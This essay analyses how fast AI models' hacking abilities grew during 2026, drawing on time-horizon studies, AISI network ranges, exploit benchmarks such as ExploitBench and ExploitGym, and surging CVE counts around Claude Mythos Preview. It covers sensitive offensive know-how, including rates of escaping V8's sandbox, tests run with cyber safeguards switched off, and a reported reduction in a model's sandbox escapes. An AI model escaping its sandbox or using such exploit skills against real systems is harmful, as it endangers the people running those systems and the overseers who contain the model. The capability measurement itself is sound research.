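Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia, also applied METR's method to hacking. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) had planned improvements to an earlier study. That study's long tasks were all competition puzzles, and each model had only one attempt per task. Peters planned to add tasks based on real software vulnerabilities, allow three to five attempts per task, and get time estimates from a paid security expert.

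In the finished study, which drew on ten security professionals, the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours. Both horizons were above the two trend lines, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. Hacking skill may therefore have been rising faster than the trend by February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

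Lyptus also gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate since 2024, without any change to the model.

Some of this gain may have come from trying again. A model that passes a given task half the time would pass it at least once in two attempts 75% of the time, even with no extra tokens. Lyptus reran only the failures, so chance on the second attempt could raise the score but not lower it. Rerunning the same failures with two million tokens would show how much of the gain came from the second attempt.

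Much of the apparent gap between models' software and hacking horizons may come from the size of the token budget rather than from hacking being harder for models. On METR's software tasks, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of around 12 hours, nearly four times its horizon on Lyptus's hacking tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored almost the same as Opus 4.6 in the Lyptus study, reached 10.5 hours there when given more tokens.

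### Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks from start to finish. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. AISI had only these two ranges in May and did not use them to calculate horizons.

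The next table gives the number of complete attacks. The first checkpoint's results come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 matched the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview on the ranges but trailed the second. Anthropic would therefore have appeared level with OpenAI in April and ahead in May, although neither company had released a new model.

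The difference between three and six successes is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would have at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The first solutions of "Cooling Tower" are further evidence of a real improvement.

Plotting a later checkpoint's score at the model's original release date can also distort a trend line, because the model seems to have reached that level earlier than it did. The error is modest if the checkpoints are close together. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, one month of ordinary progress raises the horizon by 16%. But if older models had only one tested checkpoint each, taking the better of two for the newest model also gives it an advantage.

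The success rate on complete attacks can rise suddenly even when a model improves steadily at each step, because one failed step can end the whole attempt. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p³². A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete 3% of attacks, rising to 38% at 97% per step and 72% at 99%. Real attacks are less sensitive to a single failure, because a model can retry a step or find another route. The average number of completed steps changes more gradually than the success rate. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports an average of 22 steps for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and 16 for Opus 4.6, which had never completed the whole attack.

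Results also depend on the token budget. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million and expected larger budgets to improve results further. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined were still improving at 100 million, but the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off before then, so a larger budget alone might not have added many to its six successes.

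Success on these ranges doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody is trying to stop it. It also faces no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas a real intruder might have to work more slowly or abandon the attack. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well these skills would work against defended real-world systems.

### Results since May 2026

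AISI has not published a new doubling time for models released after April, but it has tested some of them on harder ranges. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to build the hardest, Zero Energy, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers did not intend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

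| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

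AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what users of the public versions could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions made the range easier than its design suggests, though GPT-6.2 Astra still had to complete the rest of the attack without human help.

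Zero Energy became saturated the first time AISI used it on these models. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%, so success counts can no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra 2.8 times as fast and about 60% cheaper.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large but less sudden rise in capability. On one set of attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On another test, which uses real software and hardware, success on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any top-tier challenges. The jump from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy therefore probably exaggerates how abruptly skill improved.

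Other companies' models also suggest that April's jump was not a fluke. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the frontier, but it did not know whether they would repeat the recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that an open-weight model released in October did about as well as one Anthropic had released in June. The comparison covers three new ranges with stronger security, and neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The gap in months has stayed about the same, so open-weight models seem to have reached the frontier's new level at a similar pace.

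Capability has clearly kept rising since April, but these results don't show whether it has returned to its old rate of growth or is rising faster. The table assumes an 80% horizon of 14 hours in April, AISI's rough estimate for the frontier with 50 million tokens, and shows where three different doubling times would have taken it by November.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
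| 8 months | 26 hours |
| 4.7 months | 39 hours |
| 2.9 months | 75 hours |

All three are longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May. Zero Energy could help distinguish them if AISI timed human experts on it, but one range would give only one data point. Several ranges with known human completion times between about 20 and 100 hours would be much more useful.

When a model scores above the trend for hacking ability, an analyst should check whether its score is still rising at the token limit. In notes on measuring model ability, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is enough if spending more barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. For AISI's chart, this means scoring the new model and several older ones at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, plotting each checkpoint at its own date, and fitting a separate trend at each budget. If the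 new model is further ahead of the trend at the larger budget, the usual chart understates its lead. If its lead disappears at the larger budget, the model has mainly learned to do the same work with fewer tokens.

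## Claude Mythos Preview's results in exploit development

AISI's tests require several hacking skills at once. Of these, Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models was largest in exploit development. In March 2026, Anthropic described its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, it published results suggesting that its next model, Mythos Preview, could do both.

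### 181 exploits of a handful of flaws

Mythos Preview's best-known result involves flaws that Anthropic had found in Firefox 147 using Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine (the component that runs code from web pages), it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

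According to Anthropic's system card, the model made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, and succeeded in 181 (72%). To succeed, it had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere, which JavaScript alone cannot do. The test program imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages but left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. The exploits would therefore not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine.

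Almost all of the successful attempts used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one, a much smaller gap than the roughly ninetyfold difference in successful attempts. Much of the improvement was therefore in reliability, which is valuable to an attacker. The choice of flaws also affects the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two most-used flaws, probably because it had been choosing them and failing to exploit them.

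Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. In this test, the models had to find a flaw before they could exploit it. The researchers graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level in at most 175 cases, the second in about 100, and the third once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the lowest two levels, two to four times as many as Opus 4.6, and took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

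Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for exploit development and attributes the results to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This attribution is surprising at first because outside estimates put the model's general ability only one to two months ahead of trend. The way exploits are scored may be part of the explanation.

### Why a pass-or-fail score can leap

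An exploit passes a pass-or-fail test only if every step works, so gains in the success rate of each step compound, as they do in AISI's 32-step network attack. The table shows this effect for an exploit with ten independent steps.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole exploit |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step success from 60% to 90% makes a model 1.5 times as likely to complete each step and 58 times as likely to finish. A model at 60% would more likely than not produce no exploits in 100 attempts. If per-step success rose by ten percentage points every six months, test scores would stay near zero for a year and then jump.

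Per-step success rates can also be estimated from the overall scores. If the Firefox exploits took ten steps and Opus 4.6 completed them 1% of the time, it succeeded at about 63% of steps. Mythos Preview's 72% implies 97% per step, so the failure rate at each step would have fallen from 37% to 3%. With only three steps, per-step success would have risen even more, from 22% to 90%. Compounding can explain why the jump was so hard to predict from earlier scores, but the per-step gain is still very large for one generation of models.

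Real exploits do not follow this arithmetic exactly, because some steps are much harder than others. If one step stops nearly every attempt, a pass-or-fail score mainly measures success at that step. Testers have to score the steps separately to find out whether this is happening.

### Credit for each stage

In April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview properly, according to Anthropic's May 22 follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Two harder benchmarks came out in May. The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, with V8's own sandbox and other standard defences switched on. The models also received the code change that fixed each flaw, and they had 300 turns per attempt, each turn being one round of reasoning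 and one action.

ExploitBench gives credit for 16 abilities, grouped into five stages. A program checks each ability several times under randomised conditions, so a model gets no credit for claiming success or for reusing a value that worked once. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage at least once in three attempts.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
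|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gain some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Gain some control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grows at every stage, as we would expect if small advantages compound. A benchmark that stopped at triggering the flaw would have shown a lead of 37 to 27, while a pass-or-fail exploit test would have shown only the last row, 18 to 0.

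But Mythos Preview was also much better at each individual stage. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 48% of the flaws it triggered, and got outside on 15% of those. The figures for Mythos Preview are 95% and 60%, so the gap in the last row doesn't come from a single lucky breakthrough. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's chance of getting out of the sandbox at essentially 1, but they counted only the 21 flaws on which it had got out. Over all 35 flaws on which it gained control inside, leaving the sandbox was the hardest stage for this model too.

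Mythos Preview also cost about four times as much per attempt, $204 against $51 for GPT-5.5. Giving both models the same budget probably would not put GPT-5.5 ahead on this test, although *How good is Mythos?* argues that it might put GPT-5.5 well ahead. GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in 123 attempts, and four times as many attempts would be unlikely to bring it to 18 flaws. With Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it succeeded on one flaw.

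### ExploitGym and newly patched flaws

The second new benchmark shows a narrower gap. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system). Each model had two hours per flaw and started with an input that triggered it. Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for the main test, then repeated each model's successful tasks with them on.

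| Model | Defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's score is ten times that of Opus 4.6 but three times that of GPT-5.4, which was available by March. As with Anthropic's general index, part of the jump disappears when other companies' models are included. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 exploits to Mythos Preview's 12. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grows from 1.3 times to 2.1 times when the defences are on. This is again the effect expected from compounding, because the defences add further obstacles to each exploit.

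Scores on this test can understate a model's ability. Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, which is probably why it did worse than its predecessor. The time limit also lowered the scores of the strongest models. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end. A longer test would have shown a wider gap between those two models, but the researchers did not test GPT-5.5 with the six-hour limit.

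Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The effect of any extra instructions is unknown. Claude was the only judge of whether an exploit in Anthropic's trials used the intended flaw, while most other trials had two AI judges. In a check against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. At that rate, its errors would have added about five exploits to Mythos Preview's total of 157, too few to change the ranking.

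In June Anthropic tested models on flaws that software makers had recently patched. It gave the models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). Opus 4.8, a later model from Anthropic's smaller Opus line, came second in most of the tests.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
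| Trigger the Firefox flaw | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Exploit it | 8 | 2 |
| Trigger the Windows flaw | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Gain full control of Windows | 8 | 0 |

The two models performed similarly at the first stage but very differently at the last. In several Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of an exploit but could not join them together, and a pass-or-fail score of zero does not reflect that progress. The Windows result is also the best evidence here against memorisation. The flaws became public after every model's training data ended, so Mythos Preview could not have learned the exploits from published descriptions.

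### Seven months ahead on the Cyber-ECI

These comparisons show that Mythos Preview was better than other models at developing exploits, but not how far it was above the trend. Epoch AI's cyber index from June, the Cyber-ECI, is an attempt to measure this. It uses a modified version of the general ECI to combine about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development. The best scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (three to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval of one to five).

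Before then, many people had thought the two models were level, partly because some testers had used the weaker early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because of benchmark saturation. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known crashes, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated CyberGym as unsaturated and called it the strongest evidence against a large jump. But Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely to be solvable, and it suspects that the highest achievable score is lower than the 95% this implies.

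Epoch AI adjusts for unsolvable tasks by dividing each score by the ceiling, so the significance of Mythos Preview's 1.3-point lead over GPT-5.5 depends heavily on where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 95%, the adjusted scores are 87.5% for Mythos Preview and 86.1% for GPT-5.5, which is a small difference. With a ceiling of 85%, they are 97.8% and 96.2%, so GPT-5.5 would be failing nearly 4% of the solvable tasks and Mythos Preview just over 2%. On the logarithmic scale of odds that the index uses, the second gap is more than four times as large as the first.

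Epoch AI made a larger correction to ExploitGym, because many of its 898 flaws cannot be turned into a working exploit. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60% to 70% can be, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 flaws. That raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27% and GPT-5.5's from 13% to 21%. The choice of ceiling hardly matters here, because both models score far below it. The correction widens the gap between them in log-odds by only about a tenth. Epoch AI found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

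### How firm is the seven-month figure?

The sceptical May estimate in *How good is Mythos?* reached only 2.6 months at its optimistic end, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. It pooled results from AISI's small hacking exercises, CyberGym and a Microsoft test of defensive skills. None of these requires a working exploit in widely used software, which is where Mythos Preview stood out. The estimate is reasonable for general hacking skills as they could be measured in May, but it is weak evidence about exploit development.

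The seven-month figure has its own weaknesses, starting with the short baseline. Suppose the trend line starts in January 2025, 15 months before Mythos Preview, and that any error in its slope tilts it around its midpoint. If the true slope is 25% steeper, the line is 1.9 months' progress higher by April and each month of progress is worth more, so the lead falls to

(7 − 1.9) / 1.25 = 4.1 months.

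If the slope is 20% shallower, the lead rises to 10.6 months, so modest errors in the slope could account for most of the range from three to 13 months.

Many of the scores also come from the companies that made the models. Anthropic ran Claude on both new exploit benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. The set-up can also change a score considerably. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, nearly twice the 13% that Wang and colleagues found. That would be about 233 exploits, compared with Mythos Preview's 157. Mythos Preview might also score higher under OpenAI's conditions, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was better. Scores from different testers should not be plotted on the same trend line without checking that the set-ups are comparable.

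Finally, a few benchmarks produce much of Mythos Preview's lead. Epoch AI names ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench, an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether models can steal simulated money from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). SCONE-bench is the weakest evidence of the four. Epoch AI took most models' scores from the original version, which has 405 contracts. It gave Mythos Preview 100% because Cheng and colleagues wrote that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested, but they used an updated version with only 12 contracts and eight tries at each. Exploiting all 12 is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model could exploit all 405, and a perfect score can have a large effect on an index of this kind.

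Removing SCONE-bench would probably reduce the lead, but the evidence from ExploitBench and from ExploitGym with defences on would remain. The conclusion that Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in exploit development is therefore fairly secure, but it is uncertain whether it was four months ahead or ten.

### Later models against the line

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend line in April, so the line would have reached its level in November. If the model had just been early on an unchanged trend, few or no models should have beaten it before then. Claude Mythos 5 beat it modestly in June, and GPT-6 Astra beat it by a wide margin in the autumn. The clearest comparison comes from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, because Epoch AI confirmed that scores from different companies are comparable.

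| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

These scores rule out a quick return to the earlier trend. They can't show whether the change was a one-time jump or the start of a faster rate of improvement, because this test has too few earlier scores to establish the previous rate.

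ExploitBench can no longer measure progress among the strongest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it only months after its release, so GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 cannot score higher. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, Astra's score fell to 39.0%. Astra may have benefited from published accounts of the older flaws. Some of the new flaws may also not be exploitable, whereas experts knew or strongly suspected that all the original ones were. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, a large gain over the 25.95% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5, but a less dramatic one than its perfect ExploitBench score suggests.

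In Anthropic's later models, the ability to find flaws can still improve separately from the ability to exploit them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic then reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 and was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests. The larger Mythos models have so far kept their lead in exploits, which fits the view that size caused much of April's jump. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model improved at discovering vulnerabilities, but that alone does not show whether it moved further ahead in exploit development.

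The missing evidence is a trend for each stage of an exploit. ExploitBench's original comparison has no models from 2024 or early 2025, so it shows how far apart the models of spring 2026 were but not how quickly each skill had been improving. Someone could run a dozen older models on the same 41 flaws and plot, by release date, each model's chance of passing each stage it reached. If Mythos Preview's chances fit the trend, the leap in finished exploits came from gains compounding across stages. If they are well above the trend at several stages, the underlying skill jumped too. Repeating the test on newly disclosed flaws, and counting each flaw once however many exploits a model writes for it, would show whether memorisation or a few easy targets had produced the result.

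## Counts of software vulnerabilities found after April 2026

Researchers had exploit development benchmarks hard enough to show how far Mythos Preview led, but when Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The best available substitute was a count of real flaws. Companies and researchers publish the flaws they find as numbered records called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and the number of new records rose steeply during 2026.

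The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, the day it announced Mythos Preview. The project, which included up to $100 million in model credits, gave partners such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and AWS access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Either a better model or a bigger search would produce more CVEs, so the count alone can't show which caused the rise.

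### From 4,000 records a month to 17,000

Epoch AI tracked disclosures from 21 organisations (17 large vendors and four open-source groups) to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. Their high- and critical-severity disclosures were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In July, Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June figure at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos Preview. A later update (Epoch AI, 2026) raised the June figure to about 1,550 and reported about 2,500 for July, five times the pre-Mythos record. Severity ratings can change after publication, and the pre-Mythos record had also risen from about 440 to 490.

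Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts CVEs from everyone who reports them. Its figures rise more slowly at first.

| Month | All CVEs | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 3,983 | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
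| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

The total fell from March to April. High and critical disclosures were 57% above the 2025 average in April and 99% above it in May, much smaller increases than at the 21 organisations. The spring rise was therefore strongest at large vendors, several of them Glasswing partners. The biggest monthly increases came between July and October, well after Mythos Preview appeared, and growth almost stopped in November.

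VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A rival tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. By December 5, Epoch AI's count had reached about 109,000.

This was far more than specialists had expected. In February FIRST (2026), an international association of security response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 vulnerabilities for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. By the middle of the year its forecasters expected about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). But about 34,900 had already been published by the end of June, so the new forecast implied only about 5,200 a month for the rest of the year, compared with 7,815 in June. If November's pace continues, the total will pass the top of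 the February interval around December 20.

### Between finding a flaw and publishing it

Epoch AI's data give each flaw's publication date, which can be months after its discovery. Under Anthropic's current policy, software maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic makes it public. A flaw reported on April 7 could stay private until July 6. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own product can publish sooner, so some partners' use of Mythos Preview before the announcement may have raised the March count. Each month's total therefore includes flaws found at different times and with different models.

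Shortening the delay can also produce a temporary surge in published flaws, even if companies find them at a constant rate. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the delay from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. Suppose a company reports 100 high-severity flaws every month and publishes each one at its deadline. The flaws reported in November and January would both come out in February, and those reported in December and February would both come out in March. The company would publish 200 flaws in each of those two months, then go back to 100.

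Many of the flaws that Anthropic's models find are never reported. The table compares Anthropic's figures for open-source software in May with those it gave in November (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures come partly from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
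| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic says human review limits the number of reports. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that they had reviewed only about 17% of the total. In October, Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to projects that opted in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026), so the number of reports since then is a poorer guide to the number of real flaws.

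The backlog of unfixed flaws is large, though smaller than one widely quoted comparison suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 new findings since early September but only 15 new fixes, for a total of 217 fixes. That total covers only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's broader figure, which includes every finding for which a patch exists, rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. Since May, the share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one has tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

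### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that 495 flaws became known to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The number of newly known exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose 45%. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. VulnCheck concluded that the hype about AI discovery exceeded the evidence.

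Later figures are less reassuring. By November 13 VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, according to KIberblick. That is still about 1.4% of the year's CVEs, but the total number of CVEs has grown fast, so the same share means many more exploited flaws. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, the catalogue grew by about 80 entries a month in the first half of the year and about 195 a month since.

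Google counts only flaws that attackers have exploited. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 67%, close to the 79% rise for CVEs. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly building exploits for flaws that vendors had already disclosed. Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in exploit development, so counts of discovered flaws may be a poor guide to the danger from better models.

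More discoveries also mean more work for defenders. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It also describes a week of outages in November at organisations including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The outages suggested that rushed patches were breaking systems.

### Separating effort from capability

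A simple way to set up the problem is

confirmed flaws = spending × confirmed flaws per dollar.

If spending rises fivefold, the number of flaws found can also rise fivefold without any improvement in the models. But people find the easy flaws first, so extra spending yields less and less. If the number found grows with the square root of spending, a fivefold increase in spending raises it only 2.2 times. If the count still rose fivefold, better models would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.2. To estimate how much the models improved, an analyst needs to know how much spending grew and how quickly its returns fell.

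The spending was large. $100 million would pay for about 490,000 attempts at the $204 each that Mythos Preview cost on ExploitBench. OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May, and many others were searching too. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reports that by mid-May the number of CVEs issued by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, was up 476%, and that GitHub confirmed the increase came from many reporters and projects.

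VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total. This count leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products and fixed without crediting Anthropic, so it understates Mythos Preview's contribution. Even so, one model probably did not cause most of the rise. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority" of the new CVEs to AI-assisted searching in general.

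Some of the increase has nothing to do with AI. GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The count was also growing before Glasswing began. Poleg (2026), who tracks twenty large vendors, finds a rise already under way in February.

AI systems could already find serious flaws before April 2026. In June 2025 an autonomous system from the security company XBOW topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where people report flaws, according to Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. In *Anthropic’s Project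 Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is simply untrue that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. How much this matters depends on whether the models saw whole programs or only short pieces of code containing the flaws. Searching a whole program is much harder because the model also has to dismiss all the sound code.

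Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), ten of them faulty, and two models each flag nearly all of the faulty ones. The first model also flags 5% of the sound functions, so its users have to check about 500 false alarms. The second flags 0.1% of them, so its users have to check about ten. Both models would do equally well on a test that contained only faulty code, but only the second would be much use in a real search.

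Mythos Preview may have improved most at avoiding false positives and judging severity. Epoch AI concluded that these were its main advantages and that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. The model can often write a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is real. The evidence on severity is mixed, though. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

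### Different results on curl and Firefox

The best evidence against a big jump in discovery comes from curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the maintainers confirmed only one, which was of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did notably better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this to mean that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

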